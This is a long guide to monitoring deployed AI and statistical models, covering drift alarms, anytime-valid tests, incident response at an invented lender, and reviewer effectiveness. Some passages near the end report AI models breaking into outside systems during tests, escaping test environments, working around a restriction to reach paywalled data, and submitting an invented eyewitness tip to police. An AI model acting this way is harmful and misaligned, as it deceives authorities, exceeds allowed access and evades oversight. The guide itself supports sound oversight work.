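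Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0030, 0.0046 and 0.021, and the others are all above 0.10. The fourth is below its limit of 0.010 and the fifth is above its limit of 0.0125, so the procedure raises four alarms. The Bonferroni correction would have raised only one. In a week when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the lender should still expect false alarms in about one such week out of ten. For large systems that run many monitors at once, Dolin and colleagues suggest newer versions of this procedure, such as SAFFRON, which can handle tests that keep arriving.

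### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a process has changed. A Shewhart chart plots each new measurement against two lines, three standard deviations above and below the baseline. If the process hasn't changed, about one measurement in 370 falls outside the lines, so 40 weekly charts would give one false alarm about every nine weeks. These charts detect large changes quickly, but they are not sensitive to small ones, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

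A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes faster by adding them up. Each month the lender calculates

C = max(0, previous C + x − m − k)

where x is the number of defaults, m is the expected number and k is an allowance for chance. It raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the change that the chart should detect. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, 17 defaults, the lender sets k to 8.5. It sets h to five standard deviations, or 85.

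| Month | Defaults | Excess over 302.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 326 | 23.5 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 308 | 5.5 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 331 | 28.5 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 322 | 19.5 | 89.5 |

The sum passes 85 in the fifth month, although no single month came close to the Shewhart chart's upper line of 345.

A higher h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table gives the average number of measurements before an alarm for charts that detect both increases and decreases, with h in standard deviations.

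| Change in the process | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| One standard deviation | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Three standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With 40 weekly charts, an h of 4 would give a false alarm about every four weeks and an h of 5 about every twelve. For a single monthly chart of defaults, an h of 4 gives a false alarm only once in 14 years. The lender should use 4 for that chart, because an h of 5 would delay detection by two months and mean about 34 more bad loans, while a false alarm takes an analyst a few days to investigate.

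These figures assume that the measurements are independent and that the lender knows their true standard deviation. Defaults often rise together, so the standard deviation of the monthly number may be 30 instead of 17. The upper line at 345 would then give a false alarm about every 22 months instead of every 62 years. The lender should calculate the standard deviation from its own past monthly numbers.

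The lender also has to decide how far back to look. With an adaptive window, software keeps a stretch of recent data and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the process is stable and shrinks after a change. Because the window gradually loses the data showing how well the system used to perform, the lender should also keep comparing results with the original baseline.

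### Repeated looks and anytime-valid tests

An ordinary 5 percent test assumes that the analyst tests the data once, with a sample size fixed in advance. If the lender adds each week's data to the earlier data and tests the total again, every test is another opportunity for a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent after ten tests and about 37 percent after 100, and it approaches 100 percent if the testing continues indefinitely.

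*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms in monitoring scores from model judges. A standard test on a rolling window of recent scores, repeated at every new score, gave false alarms on 75 percent of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67 percent in another. A method related to CUSUM, calibrated on separate unchanged data, had false alarm rates of only 8 and 3 percent. But this method detected a switch to a slightly more lenient judge in only 8 and 40 percent of runs.

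Li's own method is an anytime-valid test, meaning its false-alarm rate stays within the set limit however often anyone checks. The judge repeatedly regrades 200 answers that already have human grades, so only a change in the judge can affect the result. The method gave false alarms on about 3 percent of unchanged streams and detected the lenient judge in 97 and 83 percent of runs. When a stricter judge made the product look worse, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset.

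Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain such tests as a game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that a system treats two groups differently. In each round, the auditor takes one decision from each group and multiplies the sceptic's money by

1 + λ × (a − b)

where a is 1 if the lender approved the applicant from group A and 0 if it refused, b is the same for group B, and λ is a stake chosen before the round. With a stake of 0.25, the money grows by a quarter if the lender approved only the applicant from group A, and shrinks by a quarter if it approved only the one from group B.

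If the lender approves both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, and the sceptic's average wealth stays at one unit. Suppose many sceptics played this game and each stopped on reaching 20 units. If more than one in 20 got there, their average wealth would exceed one unit, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, a result known as Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies the same rule to calibration, with an alarm that goes off when the accumulated evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

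If group A's approval rate is 60 percent and group B's has fallen to 46 percent, the sceptic would typically reach 20 units after about 155 pairs of applicants, a little over two days of group B's applications. But the lender's normal gap of six percentage points would also eventually take the sceptic to 20 units. Chugg and colleagues therefore offer a version that subtracts a tolerance from a − b. A tolerance of eight points allows the normal gap, but detecting the 14-point gap then takes about 820 pairs, or 12 days. Both estimates assume a well-chosen stake, which the software has to learn from the data.

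On credit, census and insurance data, this test usually raised the alarm sooner than conventional tests with the same false-alarm rate. Uncorrected conventional tests were occasionally faster, but only with very high false-alarm rates. The test can miss a brief gap, because the sceptic loses money again once the groups are treated alike.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes fairness monitors that are probably correct at each step from those that are probably correct at all steps together. A lender that buys monitoring software should ask for the second kind, because with the first, the chance of at least one error can grow with each check. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) considers an auditor who can only send cases to a system and read its answers. The auditor submits cases one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence to decide whether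 the gap between groups is within tolerance. If the system also reveals its scores, the auditor can test those too, but a gap in scores is only a proxy for a gap in decisions.

### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, combine a harm threshold with an anytime-valid test. Their method, which later work calls supervised risk monitoring, raises an alarm when

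lower bound on current average error > upper bound on baseline error + tolerance

Suppose the invented clinic's influenza model was wrong for 11 percent of 2,000 patients at the baseline. The true baseline rate may be higher, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that covers the difference with any chosen probability:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the acceptable risk that the margin is too small. With 2,000 cases and a risk of 2.5 percent, the margin is √(3.689/4,000), or about 0.030. The upper bound is therefore 14 percent, and adding a tolerance of five percentage points gives a limit of 19 percent.

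The current error rate needs a wider margin, because it has to hold at every look. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that, for errors counted as 0 or 1 and the same risk of 2.5 percent, becomes

margin = 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln 208) / t)

where t is the number of new cases. The table shows what this costs the clinic.

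| New patients with known results | Margin for one look | Margin for every look | Alarm if observed error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 points | 9.1 points | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | 23.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points | 21.1% |

After 2,000 patients, the error rate has to more than double before the alarm goes off. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only where simplicity is vital. Other bounds account for how much the errors vary, which makes them narrower when errors are rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these bounds detected harmful changes sooner.

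The rule raises no alarm when the evidence is inconclusive. A hospital that considers a missed failure worse than an unnecessary stop could instead raise an alarm whenever it cannot rule out an error rate above 16 percent. But if the error rate were still 11 percent, the alarm would stay on until about 1,700 patients had known results.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether their method ignores harmless changes. They altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. The method consistently raised an alarm only for digits that had been moved and distorted, although this alteration looked the mildest to a person. The method also works when labels arrive late.

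### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Labels are often too expensive to collect in large numbers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add synthetic labels, which are another model's guesses at the correct answers. At each step, they estimate the error rate as

η × (average synthetic error, unlabelled cases) + average of (true error − η × synthetic error), labelled cases

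The first part uses many cases with little labelling effort, and the second corrects the labelling model's mistakes, much like the correction for the lender's model judge. The number η sets the weight of the synthetic labels. If they track the true errors closely, the estimate varies less from step to step, so the margin can be narrower and the alarm earlier. The software chooses η from recent steps and reduces it when the labelling model is poor. A short record of past steps works better for sudden changes, and a long one for gradual changes.

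The method guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however bad the synthetic labels are. The guarantee requires independent cases, errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and at least one true label at every step, although Zhang and colleagues call it assumption-free. The labelled cases must also come from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so the guarantee would not hold if the lender's staff graded only the chatbot conversations that looked suspicious.

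In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Source of synthetic labels | Average alarm with them | Average alarm without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | A larger model | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| The same, with a different error measure | The monitored model itself | Step 760 | Step 790 |
| Answering questions with a language model | Another language model | Step 500 | Step 530 |
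| Decoding radio signals | The monitored model itself | Earlier | Later |

Synthetic labels modestly shortened the delay before an alarm. In the first task, the true error passed the limit at step 600, and synthetic labels cut the delay from 200 steps to 160. A method without any true labels never raised an alarm during that test. In the question-answering task, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the delay fell from 250 steps to 220. A better labelling model led to an earlier alarm in that task, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small model. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay every alarm in the table.

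The lender can't use this method for new loans because they have no true labels yet, but it could use it for its chatbot, which already has grades from both humans and a model judge.

### Running averages and sudden failures

Both methods track the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of good results can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the clinic's model is wrong for 11 percent of patients for 1,000 days, and then a fault makes it wrong for half of them. The average does not reach 16 percent for another 147 days, even without any margin for chance. If monitoring had begun only 50 days before the fault, the average would reach 16 percent in eight days. Zhang and colleagues report quick alarms after sudden changes in their experiments, but a system that has worked well for years has a much longer record, which dilutes the failure.

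Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. With a 5 percent limit for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks, and with a 1 percent limit it is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a related method whose expected delay shrinks as the harm grows. The clinic should also have a crude daily limit, such as 30 errors in the last 100 patients, to catch obvious failures.

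*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies restarted tests to models that predict when US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. It uses separate alarms for the level of early repayment, which recalibration can correct, and for the slope, which measures how strongly early repayment rises with the model's score.

For a model retrained every year, simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78 percent of the month-to-month variance in AUC in the data used to develop the method and 70 percent in later data. A lender with an alarm on monthly AUC could therefore spend much of its time investigating movements caused by chance and changes in the mix of loans.

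The later data began in January 2016, and the level alarm first went off in January 2018. In April 2018 the restarted test detected a weaker slope in a model that had not been retrained since 2015. A separate test checked whether the slope had fallen below a fixed tolerance, and it raised no alarm in nearly ten years. The weakening was probably real, but there was no strong evidence that it was large enough to matter.

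### Simple charts or formal guarantees

A formal guarantee holds only if the data meet its assumptions. Han and Qu (*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, 2026) used an alarm based on an anytime-valid test to control automatic corrections to forecasting models. The test assumes that the order of the scores carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, the alarm went off in at most one run out of 60. On five unaltered real datasets, it went off in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed about seven. It also went off in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift when the scores came from the full correction system.

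The false alarms did damage because each one triggered a correction. In one weather forecast, repeated corrections increased an error to 12 times what it would have been without them. A fixed cut-off with no guarantee protected the forecasts well against isolated false readings, though it greatly increased one model's errors on clean weather data. Loan data could violate the same assumption, because neighbouring months share the same economy.

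The practical case for control charts is strong. The head of credit risk can see five high months in a row, write the date of a branch closure on the chart and explain both to the board. Few people in that meeting would know how to interpret a sceptic's 14 units of money. But charts also rely on assumptions, and Li's results show that a familiar test can fail badly when software repeats it at every new score.

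The lender should use charts for its monthly defaults and approvals, because it checks these figures infrequently and staff need to understand the pattern. An anytime-valid test suits the chatbot, because software checks new grades all day. The test is also useful when an alarm could start a dispute with the provider, because both sides can agree on the false-alarm limit beforehand.

Whichever method it chooses, the lender should first run it on two years of its own data without known problems and count the alarms. It can then add 17 defaults to every month after a chosen date and measure how long the method takes to raise an alarm.

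## From an alarm to a decision

Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", but they offer no plan. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies mention procedures for responding to problems without describing any. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) argues that governance often stops at reporting, and proposes escalation states that tie measurements to decisions about a system's use. Alsayed works at an AI assurance firm and evaluated the scheme mainly on facial recognition, so there is little evidence yet that it helps.

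An organisation can still write its own plan. The invented lender could use the plan below for any alarm that calls for a decision, such as a selection-rate ratio under 0.80. Deadlines are counted in working days after the alarm.

| Step | Who acts | Who may overrule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the figures | Analyst | Owner | 1 |
| Judge severity and count the people affected | Analyst | Owner; the outside statistician may raise the rating | 2 |
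| Contain the harm | Owner or deputy | Nobody may block a stop; only the board may end one | 2, or at once if the harm is severe |
| Find the cause | Analyst, with the provider and data suppliers | Outside statistician | 7 |
| Choose a remedy | Owner | Board | 9 |
| Approve it | Outside statistician, plus the board if lending policy changes | Board | 12 |
| Tell those who must know | Head of compliance | Board may add recipients but not remove any | 15, or the legal deadline if earlier |
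| Record the decision | Deputy | Internal auditor | 15 |

### Checking the figures and counting the people

On 1 October the lender's September figures show that it approved 46 percent of group B's applicants, down from 54 percent, while group A's rate is still 60 percent. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is now 0.77. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall this large, but a faulty count could. The analyst recounts the approvals from the logs, looks for missing or duplicated applications, and checks that there are as many applicants whose group the lender knows as before. The model's recommendations to approve group B's applicants fell as much as the final approvals, so loan officers did not cause the change.

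Severity depends on how many people the system harms, how badly, and whether the organisation can undo the harm. Group B lost 160 approvals in September, but refusals for "short credit history" rose by 172, from 618 to 790, and 12 of the additional refusals went to people in group A. Those 12 are too few to change group A's approval rate visibly, and an analyst who looked only at group B would have missed them. The lender can still offer all 172 people a loan, although some may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher interest rate.

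The first count of affected people or cases is often too low. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The lender could make the same mistake by searching only September's applications if the fault began in August.

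### Containing the harm before the cause is known

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses reported too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Its committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

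*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured sepsis model alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, comparing the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

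The often-quoted 43 percent rise in alerts comes from this comparison, so it did not prompt the pause. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model had become less accurate, and the rise alone does not show that it had. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Finlayson and colleagues, however, call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

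The hospital had a good reason to act without settling this. Even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward, and Wong and colleagues note that the usual response to an alert is meant for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Pausing the alerts also carried a risk, because the model may have been flagging some patients with sepsis before staff recognized it. A hospital in this position should keep calculating the scores but hide them from staff, so that it can check later what the alerts would have caught.

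Some harms happen too fast for a committee to decide what to do, so an organisation has to authorise the response in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor for models that try to escape their test environment. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The extra refusals share a stated reason, short credit history, so the lender can keep lending. From Monday 5 October, loan officers review every refusal made for that reason before the applicant hears about it. By then the lender has wrongly refused about 195 people.

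### Finding the cause

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of such failures into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A hospital may switch to new diagnostic codes, acquire rural clinics, or record sepsis more often because insurers have begun to pay more for treating it. Finlayson and colleagues want both the committee and front-line staff to look for these changes. They also recommend telling staff who report a problem what the committee did about it, since people who get no answer may stop reporting.

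The lender's analyst first checks the 500 old applications that the lender resubmits every week. Their scores have not changed, so the model is the same. Next the analyst looks at 300 people who applied in September and had also applied a year earlier. Thirteen of them now have a shorter credit history than they did the year before. The credit bureau confirms that on 1 September it stopped counting mobile phone contracts when it calculates the age of a person's oldest account. A phone contract was the oldest account for 400 applicants in group B and 30 in group A.

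The daily check for missing data had raised no alarm, because the field still contained plausible numbers. The population stability index had not moved much either. If the 430 applicants dropped from a band that held 30 percent of all applicants to one that held 10 percent, the index would be 0.022, far below the usual limit of 0.1.

The supplier explanation is plausible but unproven, so the analyst tests it by recalculating the old field from the full list of accounts, which the bureau still sends, and scoring the 430 applications again. Approvals return exactly to baseline, rising from 920 to 1,080 in group B and from 4,788 to 4,800 in group A. If only half the lost approvals had come back, the analyst would have had to look for a second cause.

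### Nine possible remedies

| Remedy | When it fits | Evidence it needs | How it can do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The change is small and may be chance | A date by which someone will decide | The harm continues |
| Add human review | The errors fall in a recognisable set of cases | A trial showing that reviewers catch them | Reviewers add errors of their own |
| Adjust the cut-off | The ranking is sound, but the balance of errors is wrong | Outcomes on both sides of the cut-off | One kind of error replaces another |
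| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound, but predictions are too high or low | Enough recent outcomes | Gaps between groups may widen |
| Retrain | Inputs now relate differently to outcomes | Recent outcomes, some kept back for testing | The new model learns from distorted outcomes |
| Roll back | An update caused the fault | The old version passes today's tests | Old faults return |
| Restrict use | The system fails for one product or site | Good results for the remaining uses | People outside the limits get a slower service |
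| Suspend | The harm is severe or its cause unknown | A credible report | People lose whatever the system did well |
| Retire | Repairs have failed, or something simpler works as well | A comparison with the replacement | Nobody measures the replacement |

**Recalibration** leaves the model alone and corrects its predictions. The procedure that Davis and colleagues used on surgical models could keep the current model or choose one of three corrections. The two simpler ones follow the formula

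new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where log-odds means the natural logarithm of the odds. An intercept correction changes only a and keeps b at 1. If borrowers default at 7 percent instead of a predicted 5 percent, a is 0.36, and predictions of 2, 5 and 8 percent become 2.8, 7.0 and 11.1 percent. Linear recalibration also changes b, which pulls predictions closer together or pushes them apart. Flexible recalibration fits a curve, which the lender would need if its safest borrowers had begun to default more than the others, and a curve takes more outcomes to estimate. If the best value of b is close to zero, nearly everybody gets the same prediction, and it is time to replace the model.

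Recalibration can change who gets a loan even though it keeps the ranking of applicants by risk. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent. After the intercept correction, it would also refuse everyone whose old prediction was between 7.2 and 10 percent. That may be the right decision, but the board should make it knowingly.

Raising a system's cut-off, the score at which it acts, reduces false alarms but makes it miss more true cases. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient. Both measures reduce alerts, which makes a weak model easier to tolerate but no more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) calculated that silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

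Setting a separate cut-off for each group is the quickest way to close a gap, but it is also the legally riskiest. In hiring, a 1991 amendment to the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such clause, but it forbids lenders to treat applicants worse on those grounds. A rejected applicant from group A whose score would have been enough in group B would have an obvious claim. EU law permits some measures that compensate for disadvantage, but a lender should take legal advice before relying on them.

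Recalibrating one group separately carries much the same risk. If group B's borrowers default only 0.70 times as often as predicted, the lender could multiply their predictions by 0.70. With a limit of 10 percent, it would then accept people in group B with an original prediction of up to 14.3 percent, which amounts to a separate cut-off. Statistically, this is fairer than overstating their default risk, but it is safer to find the input that causes the overstatement and correct it for everyone.

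Retraining an outdated model depends on records that the model may have altered. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation with intensive-care data in which models that predicted kidney injury and death could impair their own later performance and that of other models. When a warning helps prevent harm, the high-risk patient looks safe in the records. Before retraining, a hospital should therefore mark the patients whose treatment changed because of a warning from any model.

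**Rollback** is fast when the old version is still available. In 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. But rollback doesn't fix problems caused by a change in the data, and an old model may be unable to read a new data format.

**Retirement.** Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. In tests, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background too often, so the city reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, new gaps appeared in the 2023 live pilot, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city ended the project, though it could have reweighted the data again. The first correction had reduced the gap in tests but hadn't prevented new ones in the pilot, and a false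 flag exposes an applicant to an investigation.

### What the lender's options cost

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender €500 and a default costs it €4,000. At a default rate of 5 percent, the average loan earns 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 4,000, or €275. The 172 lost loans therefore cost the lender about €47,000 a month in profit.

| Option | Cost to the lender | Effect on the 172 people a month |
|---|---|---|
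| Wait for another month's figures | €47,000 | Still refused |
| Review 790 refusals a month by hand | €10,500 a month in wages | Most get their loans |
| Lower the cut-off for everyone | €54,000 a month in new losses, plus most of the €47,000 | Most still refused |
| Lower the cut-off for group B | Legal claims | The 12 in group A still refused |
| Return to the previous model | €47,000 a month | Still refused, since it reads the same field |
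| Retrain on the new field | €80,000 once, and €47,000 a month until it is ready | Refused for several more months |
| Rebuild the old field from the account list | €12,000 once | All get their loans after two weeks |
| Stop lending | €1.57 million a month | Refused, along with 5,708 others |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone would treat the wrong problem, even though it looks fair. To bring group B's approval rate back to 54 percent, the lender might have to approve about 640 more people, most of them in group A. Group A's rate would then rise to about 66 percent, so the ratio of group B's rate to group A's would recover only to 0.82. If 13 percent of the additional borrowers default, the lender would lose an average of €85 on each additional loan.

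The owner chooses to rebuild the old field and to keep the manual review until the rebuilt field works. The review takes about 263 hours a month, nearly two full-time jobs, so it makes sense only as a temporary measure. The lender will also have to maintain the rebuilt field on its own, and the field depends on the bureau continuing to send the account list.

### Approving the remedy

The person who designed a repair should not be the only one to approve it. At the lender, the outside statistician checks the rebuilt field against the bureau's original values, which the lender still has for August's applications. The values should match for every applicant. The repair restores the existing policy, so the board does not have to vote on it, as it would have for a lower cut-off.

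Sometimes a repair is needed before it can be fully checked. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. They suggest informing the relevant people of the model's limitations and applying controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The exception should have an end date, because a temporary repair that works tolerably well is easy to forget.

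### Who has to know

Participants in NIST's workshops asked when to report a finding up or down the chain of suppliers and users, and where to report concerns about a model's behaviour rather than a security flaw. Rao and colleagues cite research that found no central body to receive reports of serious AI flaws and found that public incident databases each use their own criteria. An organisation should therefore list who will receive its reports before it has a finding to report.

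The lender's risk committee gets a monthly page with the number of alarms, the decisions taken and any missed deadlines. The risk register, a list of known risks with an owner for each, gets a new entry: "A data supplier can change the meaning of a field without telling us." The entry also covers the lender's other models, since any that use the same field probably have the same fault. The board hears immediately about anything that may have broken the law.

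The lender needs to tell the bureau and the model's provider, because other lenders probably use the same field. The head of compliance has to decide, with legal advice, whether the refusals count as unlawful discrimination. If they do and the AI Act's duties apply, the 15-day period for reporting a serious incident may already have started. The lender also writes to the 195 people it wrongly refused. It gave them a false reason, so it owes them a correction as well as a new decision.

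### A false police tip found after 72 days

An organisation can carry out every later step quickly and still be late if nobody notices the event. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model invented an eyewitness account and submitted it.

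Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its own account two days after that. It took eight times as long to find the tip as it then took to tell the police. The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

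Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, such as working around a restriction to reach paywalled data, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. That describes the outcome fairly, but a spam filter prevented the harm, not Anthropic, and an investigator who had received the tip could have spent days on it. An organisation should rate such an event by what could easily have happened as well as by the actual outcome.

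The model was being tested internally, so monitoring only customers' conversations would have missed the incident. Any test that can reach real websites needs the same live checks as a released system. Anthropic has since cut web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less reliable, because a model may behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one.

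### Changing later tests

Rao and colleagues want findings from live use to improve pre-release tests. The lender's weekly test could not have caught the changed field, because it resubmits stored data instead of requesting new data from the bureau. The lender therefore recruits 50 staff volunteers and requests their records from the bureau every week. The change affected 4.3 percent of applicants. If the volunteers resemble applicants overall, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one volunteer's history would have shortened, and the lender would have known within a week instead of a month. The lender will also score recent applications with both the old and new data, and compare the results by group, before it accepts any change a supplier announces.

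### The decision record

A record of the decision lets someone who was not there judge it by what people knew at the time. The record should include the rejected options and any disagreement, which people forget first. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies add that documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 October: ratio 0.77 for September, against a limit of 0.80 |
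| Figures | Analyst recounted them on 2 October and found no error |
| People affected | About 195 wrongly refused from 1 September to 4 October, 14 of them in group A |
| Containment | Owner ordered manual review of refusals for short credit history from 5 October |
| Cause | Credit bureau stopped counting phone contracts on 1 September; analyst confirmed it on 9 October by rescoring 430 applications |
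| Decision | Owner, 13 October: rebuild the old field by 30 October for €12,000 |
| Rejected | General cut-off (loses money, misses the cause); cut-off for group B (legal risk); previous model (same field); retraining (too slow); suspension (out of proportion) |
| Disagreement | Head of lending wanted to wait for October's figures; owner refused because of the continuing harm |
| Approval | Outside statistician, 16 October, after matching the rebuilt field to August's data |
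| Told | Board, bureau, provider and the people refused; legal advice on reporting to the authorities attached |
| Changes | Weekly test with volunteers; bureau contract to require notice of changed fields |
| Follow-up | Analyst reports November's ratio on 1 December; owner reopens the case if it is below 0.86 |

November is the first full month with the rebuilt field, and its ratio should be close to 0.90. The monthly figure typically varies by about 0.02, so a result below 0.86 would suggest the lender had fixed only part of the problem.

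## Keeping human reviewers effective

The hypothetical lender's manual review of refusals protects applicants only if the loan officers notice which refusals are wrong, so the lender has to measure the officers' work as well as the model's. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) makes the general case on theoretical grounds. It treats people and the model as one system because the model's outputs shape people's decisions, and those decisions shape the data the model later receives.

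### Measuring a reviewer's work

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change, is simple to count but easy to misread. In the table below, reviewers at each of two hypothetical organisations check 1,000 recommendations and override 20.

| | Excellent system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 19 | 15 |
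| Right ones overridden | 1 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Agreement when the system is right | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Agreement when the system is wrong | 5% | 85% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 90 |

Only agreement when the system is wrong clearly separates the two. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call this rate undercorrection and pair it with its opposite:

undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

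overcorrection = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

The lender knows roughly what override rate to expect in this case. In a full month with the faulty credit bureau field, 172 of 790 refusals for short credit history are wrong, so an attentive officer should overturn about 22 percent of these refusals. An officer who overturns 5 percent is missing most of the wrong ones. Once the lender repairs the field, an attentive officer's override rate should fall close to zero.

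Usually nobody knows how many outputs are wrong, and then the best way to measure reviewers' effectiveness is to plant errors. A supervisor adds cases that have a known correct answer but a wrong output, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the cases before any decision goes out. Reviewers should know that such cases exist but not which ones they are.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A lender that planted only typing errors would therefore overrate its officers. A lender would also need to pool several months of results,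 because an officer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from 46 to 88 percent.

Review time is weaker evidence. In the same experiment, people spent as long on wrong figures as on right ones. Time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although longer times were associated with higher accuracy after adjustment for other differences between participants. Extreme review times are still worth checking. For example, an officer who confirms a refusal after 30 seconds has not properly reviewed an application that needs 20 minutes.

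A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have trusted the model too much, or may not have known the answer. To distinguish the two, the lender can have officers record their own judgement on some cases before they see the model's recommendation. It then counts how often officers abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to a 2012 review of automation bias. If most officers were wrong before they saw the recommendation, they need training in credit assessment rather than warnings about AI.

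### How often people follow wrong advice

Training in AI does not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic score of 73.3 percent in that group, compared with 84.9 percent in the group with unaltered suggestions.

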